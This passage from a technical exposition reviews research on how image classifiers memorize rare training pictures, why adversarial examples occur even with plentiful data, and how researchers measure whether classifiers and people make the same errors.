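The direct way to measure memorization is to remove one picture, train again many times, and repeat this for every picture. For 50,000 pictures, that takes millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a way to estimate it with far fewer runs. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a different random 70% of the training pictures. For any given picture, about 1,400 networks had trained on it and about 600 had not. The difference in accuracy between the two groups on that picture estimates its memorization score. The difference in their accuracy on a test picture estimates how much the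 training picture affects accuracy on that test picture.

About 32% of the ImageNet training pictures had memorization scores of at least 0.3. These were a mix of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled pictures. Removing them and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number at random. So the pictures that look least useful contributed more to accuracy than average ones, presumably because most average pictures resemble many others.

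The effect is modest, though. The two losses differ by only 0.8 points, and removing the oddest pictures, almost a third of the training set, lowers a network's accuracy by 3.4 points. That averages about $0.11/n$ per removed picture, compared with $0.47/n$ in the Zipf example. The comparison is rough because a memorized picture need not be a singleton, but it suggests that the Zipf example overstates the loss for ImageNet.

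Feldman and Zhang also tested the theory's more specific prediction that some test pictures depend heavily on one particular training picture. They looked for pairs from the same class in which the training picture had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test picture by at least 15 percentage points. On ImageNet, they found 1,641 such pairs, which included 1,462 different test pictures, or 2.92% of the test set. For 1,298 of these test pictures, only one training picture had an influence that large. In most pairs, a person can easily see the resemblance.

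A further experiment used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The team removed every training picture that belonged to a high-influence pair, at most 1,015 out of 50,000, and retrained the network 100 times. Overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test pictures in the pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Removing the training pictures therefore hurt accuracy mainly on a small set of test pictures, as the theory predicts for singletons.

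These results look stronger than they are for two reasons. The team chose the training pictures because this particular test set contained a match for them, so the same pictures would probably help less on a new test set. Also, influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken in one session, much like the consecutive camera-trap frames that made Liu and Burghardt's first test too easy. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and in those pairs the two pictures looked alike but usually came from different series. The 15-point cut-off also excludes weaker influences, which the estimates were too noisy to identify reliably.

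To save time, Feldman and Zhang tried retraining only the last layer, using features from a network already trained on all of CIFAR-100. They found 38 training pictures with memorization scores above 0.25 this way, compared with 18,099 when they had retrained whole networks. Most of the memorization had evidently happened in the earlier layers, which had already given the unusual pictures features similar to those of other pictures in their class.

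### Can a classifier predict a group it has never seen?

The 7% in the Zipf example assumes that a classifier can only guess at a group until it has seen one member, which is too pessimistic for many groups. A network that has learned what standing horses look like may well recognise one lying down. If the classifier could get 60% of the singletons right from the other training pictures, not memorizing them would add about 3 percentage points of error in the Zipf example (40% of 8%). The bound allows for this because it includes only the singletons that the classifier gets wrong. Feldman's argument requires the labels to be unpredictable for a significant fraction of groups, and the size of that fraction depends on the data.

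How much a single example matters also depends on how finely the labels divide the pictures. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reports that on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the average memorization score and the share of pictures scoring above 0.25 both rise with the number of classes. This is expected, since training on pictures of other birds may be enough for a classifier to label an unusual one "bird" but not to name its species.

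In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) studied a mathematical model in which each input combines a few features, some of which appear only once in the training data. They proved that, if the labels contain no errors, a simple linear model that fits all the training data recovers almost all of the features it has seen, so it can handle combinations of rare features that never occurred together in training.

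In another experiment, neural networks were trained to add up the numbers shown in three small pictures. Some of the pictures were unfamiliar handwritten characters, each of which appeared exactly once in training. Networks that processed the three pictures separately could get the sum right when a test item contained two of these characters, but only if they had memorized the training data. With weight decay strong enough to prevent memorization, they did much worse. So an unseen case can be predictable, contrary to the simplest version of the theory, and memorization can become more valuable because one memorized example helps with many combinations. It is unclear how far this applies to photographs, where a horse's posture and the lighting aren't separate inputs.

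The theory also depends on learning a training picture affecting the classifier's answers on the rest of its group. Two photographs are almost never identical, so without this effect, learning one would be useless. Feldman calls the effect coupling and measures it with a number $\lambda_1$ between 0 and 1, which is high when the classifier tends to give the same answers on the training picture as on the rest of its group. The extra error from not learning a singleton is then $\lambda_1\tau_1$.

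A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training picture has full coupling if each group forms a tight, separate cluster. Feldman also proves strong coupling for certain linear classifiers, but for deep networks he argues only that it is likely. The high-influence pairs are evidence that it occurs in deep networks, at least for some pictures. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) raises the related possibility that networks trained on random labels give a new picture the label of the closest training picture by some unknown measure of distance.

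### What happens when researchers suppress memorization

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* that Feldman's score does not really measure memorization. If the training set contains two almost identical brown doves and one is removed, the network can still learn the right label from the other, so both get low scores even if the network has memorized both. On this view, the score measures how well the network can predict a picture's label from the rest of the data. The objection is fair, and it means the 32% for ImageNet may leave out many memorized pictures. It does not affect the bound, which depends on whether the classifier fits the singletons, not on how it does so.

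Becker and colleagues measure memorization differently. They give every training picture an extra random label and train an additional output layer to predict it from the network's features. The random label is unrelated to what the picture shows, so the layer can predict it only if the features contain information specific to individual pictures. On ImageNet, the layer predicted about 70% of the random labels. On CIFAR-100, this measure had almost no correlation with Feldman's score (0.08, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

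They then added a penalty for features that made the random labels predictable. This raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100. Becker and colleagues suggest that the amount of data explains the difference. The penalty pushes the network towards features that the class really shares when there are plenty of pictures per class, but when there are few, the features that the training pictures share may be accidental, like the fence behind the reserve's horses. Consistent with this, the penalty stopped helping when they trained on smaller parts of ImageNet. Near-duplicates between the training and test pictures also explain part of the loss on CIFAR-100, because memorizing a training picture helps the network classify its near-duplicate in the test set.

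The gain on ImageNet is weak evidence that memorizing less is better, which would count against Feldman. The penalty applied only to the final features, and some of the memorization moved to earlier layers. When the team penalised all the layers, memorization fell throughout the network and test accuracy did not improve.

The test on ImageNet-LT, the long-tailed version of ImageNet, bears most directly on rare classes. With the penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training pictures, while results for larger classes were mixed. This agrees with the theory, but the penalty may also have removed features the network needed to recognize rare classes at all. In a class of five pictures, the features that identify the class are hard to separate from those that identify individual pictures, so the penalty may have removed both. The experiment cannot show whether the network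 failed on rare classes because it could not memorize their odd members or because it had no useful features left for them.

### Rare pictures and wrong labels

In their survey of this research, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticize existing theories for lumping atypical pictures together with errors in the data. Memorizing an atypical picture, such as a correctly labelled brown dove, helps a classifier recognize other brown doves, whereas memorizing an error, such as a fawn mislabelled "horse", can cause mistakes on other fawns.

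Feldman accounts for wrong labels. If a mislabelled picture has many close relatives in the training set, the network can use them to detect the mistake and should not memorize the label. If the picture is a singleton, the network should still learn the given label as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. Not learning it adds an expected error of $\tau_1$ times the margin, which is the gap between the probability that the given label is right and the probability that the next most likely one is. If those probabilities are 70% and 20%, the added error is half of $\tau_1$.

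This argument concerns a training method that uses only the training set. The reserve's staff can see from the picture that the animal is a fawn and correct the label, and they can keep the one picture of a horse lying down. But they can't tell from that picture whether horses lying down will make up one in a thousand of the pictures their cameras take next year or one in a million.

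## Why do adversarial errors occur even where training data is plentiful?

A shortage of training data cannot explain the error on the altered sparrow, because the classifier had trained on thousands of bird photographs. Researchers have proposed several other causes, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) reports that there is still no consensus among them. The proposals are more compatible than they look, but they imply different effects from adding another million photographs.

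### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues, who devised the one-step attack, started from the simplest kind of classifier, a linear one, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. To raise this score, the attack adds $\varepsilon$ to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts it from every pixel with a negative one. All the effects then point the same way, and the score changes by

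$$w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 150,528 values. If $m$ is 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.007, each pixel contributes only 0.00007 on average, but the score changes by about 10.5 points. That is enough to overturn almost any lead.

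The same sum shows why the attacker has to search. If the changes to the pixels have random signs, most of them cancel. With weights of equal size, the score then typically moves by about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, which is 0.03 in this example. The change found by searching is $\sqrt{n}$ times as effective, or 388 times here, and its advantage grows with the number of pixels. The formula doesn't include the number of training pictures, although training does determine the weights.

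Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% after an attack that moved every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change is visible, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them easily. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a small change is enough to fool a linear classifier when the score $|w \cdot x|$ is far smaller than the length of the weight arrow, $\|w\|$.

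Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear to be vulnerable to adversarial errors, because designers choose units such as ReLU that behave linearly most of the time and are therefore easier to train. Their evidence was that the one-step attack, which treats the network as linear, also worked on deeper networks. One of these networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

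*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the assumption that a network is linear between a picture and its adversarial version. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and the straight line between the two pictures crossed many of them, more than a line in a random direction did. This refutes the assumption, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that small effects add up, since a series of short pieces with similar slopes can still produce a large total. The success of the one-step attack suggests that this often happens.

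Gorton and Lewis look for a similar sum inside the network. A layer that outputs 20 numbers can represent more than 20 features if few of them are present at once. The features' directions are then not quite at right angles, an arrangement called superposition, so each active feature slightly activates some of the others. This interference stays small on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can slightly activate many features, chosen so that their interference adds up on one target.

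Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. They controlled how many features a network packed in, known as superposition, by changing how often features were absent. Networks that packed in more features were generally more vulnerable to attack. Adversarial training (training on altered inputs with the correct answers) made the networks pack in fewer. In ResNet18, a real image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and only with an indirect measure of superposition. The result agreed with those from the small networks, but nobody has yet shown that reducing superposition in a real image classifier makes it more robust.

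### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Adding up explains how an attacker exploits faint patterns, but not why training makes a network respond to them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the patterns really do help to predict the class. For two classes, written $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it tends to agree with the correct label:

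$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

The feature is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to every picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a small change to the input can stop it from doing so. Suppose photographs of sparrows contain slightly more fine speckle of a certain spacing than photographs of frogs. The speckle could predict "sparrow" in millions of photographs, but a change too small to see could erase it. Ordinary training rewards a network for predicting the label by any means, so the network would use the speckle along with the beak and wings.

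To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set in which almost every label looks wrong. They took a photograph of, say, a dog, picked another class at random, such as "cat", and altered the photograph slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", though to a person it still showed a dog. They trained a new network on these altered photographs and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. If the alterations had only exploited meaningless glitches in the first network, the new network should have done little better than guessing.

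In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one, so that all the dogs became the same wrong class. A network that learned from the visible shapes would then give wrong answers on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a simplified version of ImageNet. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, later repeated the CIFAR-10 tests. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test photographs:

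| Training set | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, repeated in 2026 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The alterations may have carried over a little of the new class's visible appearance. Ilyas and colleagues cite a check by Gabriel Goh, who found that this could account for a small part of the accuracy with random labels. It doesn't explain the last row well, because the visible features there point to the wrong class.

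If this account is right, plentiful data doesn't fix the weakness and may make it worse. A network can stop relying on the fence behind the reserve's horses once the training set includes enough horses without a fence. But a non-robust feature keeps predicting the label in new photographs, so each additional batch reinforces the network's reliance on it.

The account also explains why a change computed for one network often fools another, separately trained network, since both learn similar features from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered photographs with fixed labels. The designs that learned the most from these photographs were also fooled most often by attacks computed for the original network.

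They also ran the reverse experiment, building a training set meant to keep only the features used by a robust network. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the network's robust accuracy was 42.2% for changes of up to 3/255 per pixel, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original photographs. At 8/255, its robust accuracy fell to 2.0%, while that of an adversarially trained network was 61.6%.

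Researchers disagree about the reason for this gap. According to Crawford and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took it as a sign that robust features are not enough for robustness. Crawford and colleagues' own measurements suggest that the network found non-robust features again, even in the filtered pictures. This is plausible if, as *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes, many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people see, such as a cat's whiskers. In that case, a filter could not remove one kind of feature without affecting the other.

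### Weaknesses that belong to a single network

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that non-robust features cause every adversarial error. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who made adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify ordinary pictures. Crawford and colleagues call such examples adversarial bugs and tried to measure how common they are.

For each network they attacked, researchers trained four more of the same design from different random starting weights. They concluded that an attack had used a pattern in the data if the altered picture also changed the other four networks' answers, and counted it as a bug of the one network if the others barely reacted. By the loosest of their three cut-offs for a bug, bugs made up 39.6% of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Small changes therefore often exploit quirks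 of one network, while nearly all successful changes at 8/255, a common limit in tests on CIFAR-10, exploit patterns that several networks have learned.

Two further results suggest that these are different weaknesses. Crawford and colleagues gave the altered pictures the same kinds of slight flips, crops, rotations or colour changes they had used in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, whereas pictures designed to fool only one network went back to the correct label 85.7% of the time. They also tried sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that seeks weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. It reduced the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%, but the average change needed to manipulate the shared patterns stayed at 0.013 per pixel, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network.

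The five networks had the same design and training data, so a pattern they share could also come from the design. Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and features to lie on a continuous scale. Their result still weakens any account that relies on bugs alone or features alone.

### Why an error can be near almost every input

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) asked whether even a tiny error rate could put an error close to almost every input. Instead of pictures, they used points in a 500-dimensional space, each given by a list of 500 numbers. Half of the points lay on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier had to predict which sphere each point came from.

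In "Adversarial Spheres", a network trained on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on made no errors on 20 million new points. A search for errors then moved points along their own sphere, which cannot change the correct answer. The nearest error it found was 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. A typical point was therefore much closer to an error than to other data points, even though random testing had found no errors.

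Gilmer and colleagues proved that this has to happen on the spheres. If a classifier labels a share $p$ of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance $d$ to the nearest error is, approximately, at most

$$d \lesssim \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a value on a bell curve must be to exceed a share $p$ of the others. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, the limit is $2.33/22.4$, or about 0.10. For one error in ten million it is $5.2/22.4$, or about 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer only about doubles the distance.

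Adversarial errors occur even where training data is plentiful because almost all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. Errors are as far as possible from everything else on the sphere when they all lie in a cap around one pole. On a three-dimensional globe of radius 1, a cap with 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98 above the plane of the equator. In 500 dimensions it starts at about 0.10, and a typical point on the sphere is within about 0.05 of that plane. Gilmer and colleagues found no errors when they searched in 90 dimensions or fewer.

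More data did eventually solve the problem for one classifier. Gilmer and colleagues built a simpler network whose form suited the task, with a boundary described by 500 coefficients. After training on 50 million points, every coefficient was in the correct range, so the classifier had no errors anywhere on either sphere. After training on one million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients were wrong, and adversarial errors still existed even though the estimated rate of natural errors was only about one in $10^{20}$.

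The limit probably doesn't explain much about real pictures. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data and was, on average, 6.59 away from a digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would allow errors to be about five times as far away, so something about the network or its training must bring them closer.

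Later theoretical work studies the networks themselves as a possible cause. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the same family of inequalities to convolutional networks (a standard type of image classifier) with random weights. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* continues this line of work. A network with random weights has learned nothing from data, so gaps in a training set cannot explain its sensitivity to small changes in its input.

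Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of the space of possible pictures trained networks assign to a class. They started from a picture of random noise and changed the pixels until the network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. After doing this many times, they calculated in how many independent directions the resulting pictures varied, using the participation ratio

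$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction $j$. The ratio is 1 if the pictures vary in only one direction, and it equals the number of directions if they vary equally in all of them.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so it can vary in 3,072 directions. Real photographs of one class varied in about 10 of them, but the pictures that a standard network confidently assigned to that class varied in about 3,060. Similarly, for CLIP, a model trained on a massive collection of pictures paired with text, the pictures that it matched to "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 directions, as did those that it matched to a string of random letters. The pictures that varied this widely all looked like noise to a person. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the region for each class fills so much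 of the space of possible pictures that any picture is close to every class's region.

In a comparison of 18 networks, those with lower dimensions tended to have higher robust accuracy, and getting from random noise to a confident answer took larger changes. Even the most robust networks had a dimension of about 250, far above that of real photographs. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, including deer and horses, the search from noise produced pictures that a person could recognize.

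The high dimension may partly restate the adversarial vulnerability it is meant to explain. Random noise already varies in every direction, so if a small change turns any noise picture into a confident "cat", the resulting "cats" will also vary in nearly every direction. The comparison of 18 networks found a correlation, which cannot show that lowering the dimension would make a network robust. The measurements do show that CLIP still gives confident answers for pictures unlike real ones, even after training on a very large collection.

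### Pictures that no camera would produce

The data manifold is the tiny part of the space of possible pixel patterns that real photographs occupy. On the off-manifold account, an adversarial change usually pushes a picture off this manifold, where training has done little to determine the network's answer. Training on another million photographs of birds would do little to correct errors there, because those photographs would also lie on the manifold.

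An adversarial image can lie off the data manifold and still exploit non-robust features. Suppose an attacker adds the faint speckle of a frog to a photograph of a sparrow. The speckle helps the network identify real frogs, but no camera would record it on a sparrow. The network learned the pattern from images on the manifold and applies it to an image off the manifold.

The search on the spheres found errors without leaving the data manifold, which seems to contradict the account. But that manifold has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, so at any point only one direction leads straight off it. If the measurements by Salvatore and colleagues are roughly right, the manifold of photographs has far fewer dimensions than the pixel space around it, so most directions lead off it.

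The account is very hard to test on photographs because lenses and file compression also leave faint marks, so nobody can say for certain whether a camera could have produced a particular altered picture. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, therefore invented a task in which they controlled how every picture was generated.

### The Squiggles experiment

Each picture in this task shows a curve on a grid of 60 by 60 pixels, and the classifier has to detect whether the curve crosses itself. A program picks 1,200 random numbers, which determine the shape of the curve. It calculates 100 points along the curve, checks geometrically whether the line through them crosses itself, and draws the picture. The labels are therefore correct, and the supply of pictures is practically unlimited.

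Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34, a standard image network, on 66,355,200 pictures, about 55 times as many as the ImageNet training set has, and never showed it the same picture twice. The network classified 98.75% of 98,304 new pictures correctly. It also got 98.72% right when the curves were drawn with a different formula, which suggests that it had learned something general about crossings.

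They then measured how difficult each picture was by searching for the smallest change to its 1,200 numbers that would make the curve gain or lose a crossing. This estimates the picture's distance to the true boundary between the classes without relying on the tested network's predictions. Of all the pictures, 6% were within 0.01875 of the boundary, the smallest distance they tested. Of the pictures the network got wrong without any attack, 53% were that close. Most of these natural errors were on curves whose crossing, or lack of one, is hard to see.

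Attacks on the pixels had a very different pattern, fooling the classifier on easy examples almost as easily as on hard ones. Kindermans and Staats limited the total size of the change to 0.15, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. Spread evenly over 3,600 pixels, that is 0.0025 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The attack reduced accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. The pictures on which it succeeded were about as far from the true boundary as pictures in general, and many showed a large loop with an obvious crossing.

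Two control experiments tested whether the errors occurred because the altered pictures left the data manifold. In one, the attacker could change only the 1,200 numbers that define the curve, so the program could have drawn every altered picture. Kindermans and Staats recalculated the correct label after each attack, in case the curve had gained or lost a crossing. They tried nine sizes of change, and the network was still 94.8% accurate at the most damaging size. Changes larger than that did less harm because they often turned a difficult curve into an easier one. The pictures that the network still got wrong were closer to the true boundary than typical pictures, and many look ambiguous.

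A weak search would also leave accuracy high, so this control is not conclusive by itself. The other control kept the pixel attack but changed the training. Kindermans and Staats added random noise to every training picture, with a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel, so that slightly altered pictures counted as part of the data manifold. Under the same pixel attack of size 0.15, a network trained this way had 92.84% accuracy, compared with 12.86% without the added noise. Its remaining errors, like natural errors, were mostly close to the true boundary.

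Together, the controls are good evidence that most adversarial errors in this task depended on leaving the manifold, but the noise result has other possible explanations. In a linear classifier, random noise changes the score more when the weights are larger, so training with noise favours smaller weights, which also limit how far tiny changes can add up. Kindermans and Staats say their results do not contradict the existence of non-robust features, since a few of the remaining errors were on pictures far from the boundary.

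Goodfellow and colleagues had found that training with random noise hardly helped. On handwritten digits, two networks trained with noise of up to 0.25 per pixel still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% without noise. The sizes of the attacks probably explain much of the difference between this result and the Squiggles experiment. Random noise spreads over all directions, so it moves a picture only a little in the one direction that an attacker would choose. In the Squiggles experiment, noise typically moved a picture by 0.08 in that direction, and the attack was about twice as large. On the digits, noise moved a picture by at most about 0.25 in that direction, while the attack changed all 784 pixels by 0.25, a total movement of 7. Noise would practically never move a training picture that far in the attacker's direction.

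Doubling the resolution to 120 by 120 pixels made training with noise less effective. Accuracy on ordinary pictures rose to 99.59%, and the worst attack confined to the manifold reduced it only to 98.62%. A noise-trained network kept 96.50% accuracy under a pixel attack of size 0.15. But with four times as many pixels, the same change per pixel has a total size of 0.30, and under that attack accuracy fell to 88.52%. The space around the manifold grows very quickly with the number of pixels and the size of the attack, so Kindermans and Staats don't expect the method to scale indefinitely. They note that training with noise had protected networks much less in earlier tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They think an ImageNet with more pictures and cleaner labels would still have adversarial examples.

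They also trained the network on smaller sets for the same number of steps. Its natural error rate, measured on ordinary test pictures, was 10.65% with about 33,000 training pictures, 2.05% with about 2 million, and 1.25% with the full 66 million. Going from the smallest of these sets to the full one removed nearly nine tenths of the natural errors, but an invisible change to the pixels could still make the network fail on most pictures. The attack results are all for networks trained on the full set, so they don't show whether training on less data would have lowered robust accuracy.

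In this task, 65.2% of the curves do not cross themselves and 34.8% do, so neither class is rare. The smaller training sets kept the same proportions, so they show the effect of having few examples of a class, but they cannot show what happens when that class is also heavily outnumbered by another, as the reserve's horses are.

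## Which of these errors would a person also make?

Most of the natural errors in the Squiggles experiment were on curves that a person might also misjudge, while many of the adversarial errors were on curves with an obvious crossing. But natural errors aren't always ones a person would make. Labelling the reserve's horse "deer" was a natural error, but nobody who knows horses would make it with a clear picture.

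A person would not mistake the horse for a deer, but can see why the classifier did, because both are large hoofed animals. Anybody who knew that the training data was full of deer could also have more or less predicted the error, by guessing that "deer" was the most likely wrong answer. A person would not mistake the altered sparrow for a frog either, but in this case they can't see why the classifier did and could not have predicted it. They see an ordinary sparrow and nothing that suggests a frog.

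### Which person?

Whether a person would make the same error depends on who the person is. A classifier that confuses a kuvasz with a Great Pyrenees, both large white dogs, is making an error that most people would also make, though a breeder probably would not.

*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) compared two networks with the most accurate of several people who had labelled the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures for an earlier study. An answer counted as correct if it named anything that was really in the picture. The person got 99.0% of the objects right but only 95.4% of the animals and other organisms. The better network, Greedy Soups, got 98.8% and 98.4%. The difference on objects is two pictures at most, but on organisms the person made almost three times as many errors as the network. The person had studied the list of classes, and someone who hadn't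 would do much worse.

An adult has also seen horses in fields, films and picture books, while the reserve's classifier was trained on a couple of dozen photographs of them. When the adult does better, the reason may be experience more than ability to learn. A fairer test would use an animal that is new to both and give the person the same couple of dozen pictures to study. Even then, the person would have spent a lifetime looking at other animals.

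### How to count shared errors

Photographs have no measure of difficulty like the distance to the true boundary in the Squiggles task, so researchers show people and classifiers the same pictures and check whether they misclassify the same ones. Comparing accuracy can't show this, because two observers who both get 80% right may have no errors in common.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. It applies Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between two raters, to whether each answer was right or wrong:

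$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is the share of pictures on which the two observers were both right or both wrong, and $c_{exp}$ is the share expected from their accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ if their errors were unrelated. Kappa is 1 if the observers always succeed and fail together, 0 if they do so as often as expected by chance, and negative if they do so less often.

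Suppose a person and a classifier each label the same 100 pictures and each get 80 right. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on about 64 pictures and both wrong on about 4, so $c_{exp}$ is 0.68. Suppose they were actually both right on 70 and both wrong on 10. Then $c_{obs}$ is 0.80, and kappa is $(0.80 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68)$, or about 0.38.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two observers are equally accurate, kappa is the share of results one would have to copy from the other, with the rest left to chance, to produce the same overlap. In the example, it's as if the classifier had copied the person's success or failure on 38% of the pictures.

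Kappa measures only whether two observers are right or wrong on the same pictures, not which wrong answers they give. If a person calls a horse a donkey and a classifier calls it a wild boar, they count as agreeing. So a high kappa shows that two observers find the same pictures hard, but not that they make the same errors.

Kappa also depends on accuracy. Suppose the person still gets 80 pictures right but the classifier gets 95, and the 5 it gets wrong are all pictures that the person also gets wrong. Then $c_{exp}$ is 0.77 and $c_{obs}$ is 0.85, so kappa is only about 0.35, lower than in the first example, even though the person shares all of the classifier's errors. A classifier with no errors gets a kappa of 0 with any person who makes some. To compare classifiers of different accuracy, Klein and colleagues therefore advise choosing pictures that people get right about half the time.

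### How far apart people and classifiers are

Geirhos and colleagues used data from an experiment in which people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose among 16 everyday categories, such as "car", "dog" and "chair". In one set, each of the 1,280 pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these, kappa averaged 0.331 between people, but only 0.068, barely above chance, between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network of quite different design, had a kappa of 0.711 with each other. The two networks evidently found these pictures hard for the same reasons, which were mostly not the reasons people found them hard.

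These networks are old, and the size of the gap depended on the pictures. With plain black silhouettes, the more accurate networks were also more consistent with people. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, a 2025 reanalysis, attributes the low consistency values at least partly to the large accuracy differences between people and networks.

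Klein and colleagues checked how many of these findings hold once the uncertainty is properly estimated. They reanalysed a later, larger set of tests called model-vs-human, which compares 52 networks with people on 17 kinds of distorted or stylised pictures. People were still clearly more consistent with one another than with the networks. But the uncertainty ranges of neighbouring networks in the ranking all overlapped, so the data can't support most claims that one network is more human-like than another. In their simulations, even 400 pictures left an uncertainty range about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks.

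Newer models are closer to people. *LAION-C* (2025), a test designed for models trained on web-scale data, reports kappas between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and models, and concludes that the differences are still quite large. The model-vs-human test has more recent results too, and one of them changes what the gap seems to mean. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found that simply blurring the pictures before giving them to a classifier made its errors much more like people's:

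| Observer compared with people | Kappa | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 0.43 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk and enlarged again | 0.35 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |

OpenCLIP is an open-source version of CLIP. Imagen, an image generator that researchers had adapted to classify pictures, held the previous record. Wolff and colleagues point out that Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail, and that shrinking alone was enough to raise OpenCLIP's score above Imagen's. Some had instead taken Imagen's score as a sign that generating images makes a model see more like people do.

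Wolff and colleagues' explanation is that the people in these tests didn't receive much of the fine detail either, because the optics of the eye and the first stages of visual processing filter it out, especially when a picture appears for only a fifth of a second. The classifier, by contrast, receives every pixel. The researchers chose the strength of the blur by trying several on the test itself, which could have inflated the result. But a filter based on separate measurements of human sensitivity to detail did almost as well, with a kappa of 0.365.

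The blur also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to the human level, and equal accuracy makes a high kappa easier to reach, but this is probably not the main reason for the gain. Even without blur, average accuracies of 72% and 78% allowed a kappa as high as 0.84, although the limit may be lower for some kinds of distortion. So a good part of the original gap seems to come from detail that the classifier could use and people couldn't, though a gap of 0.06 remains.

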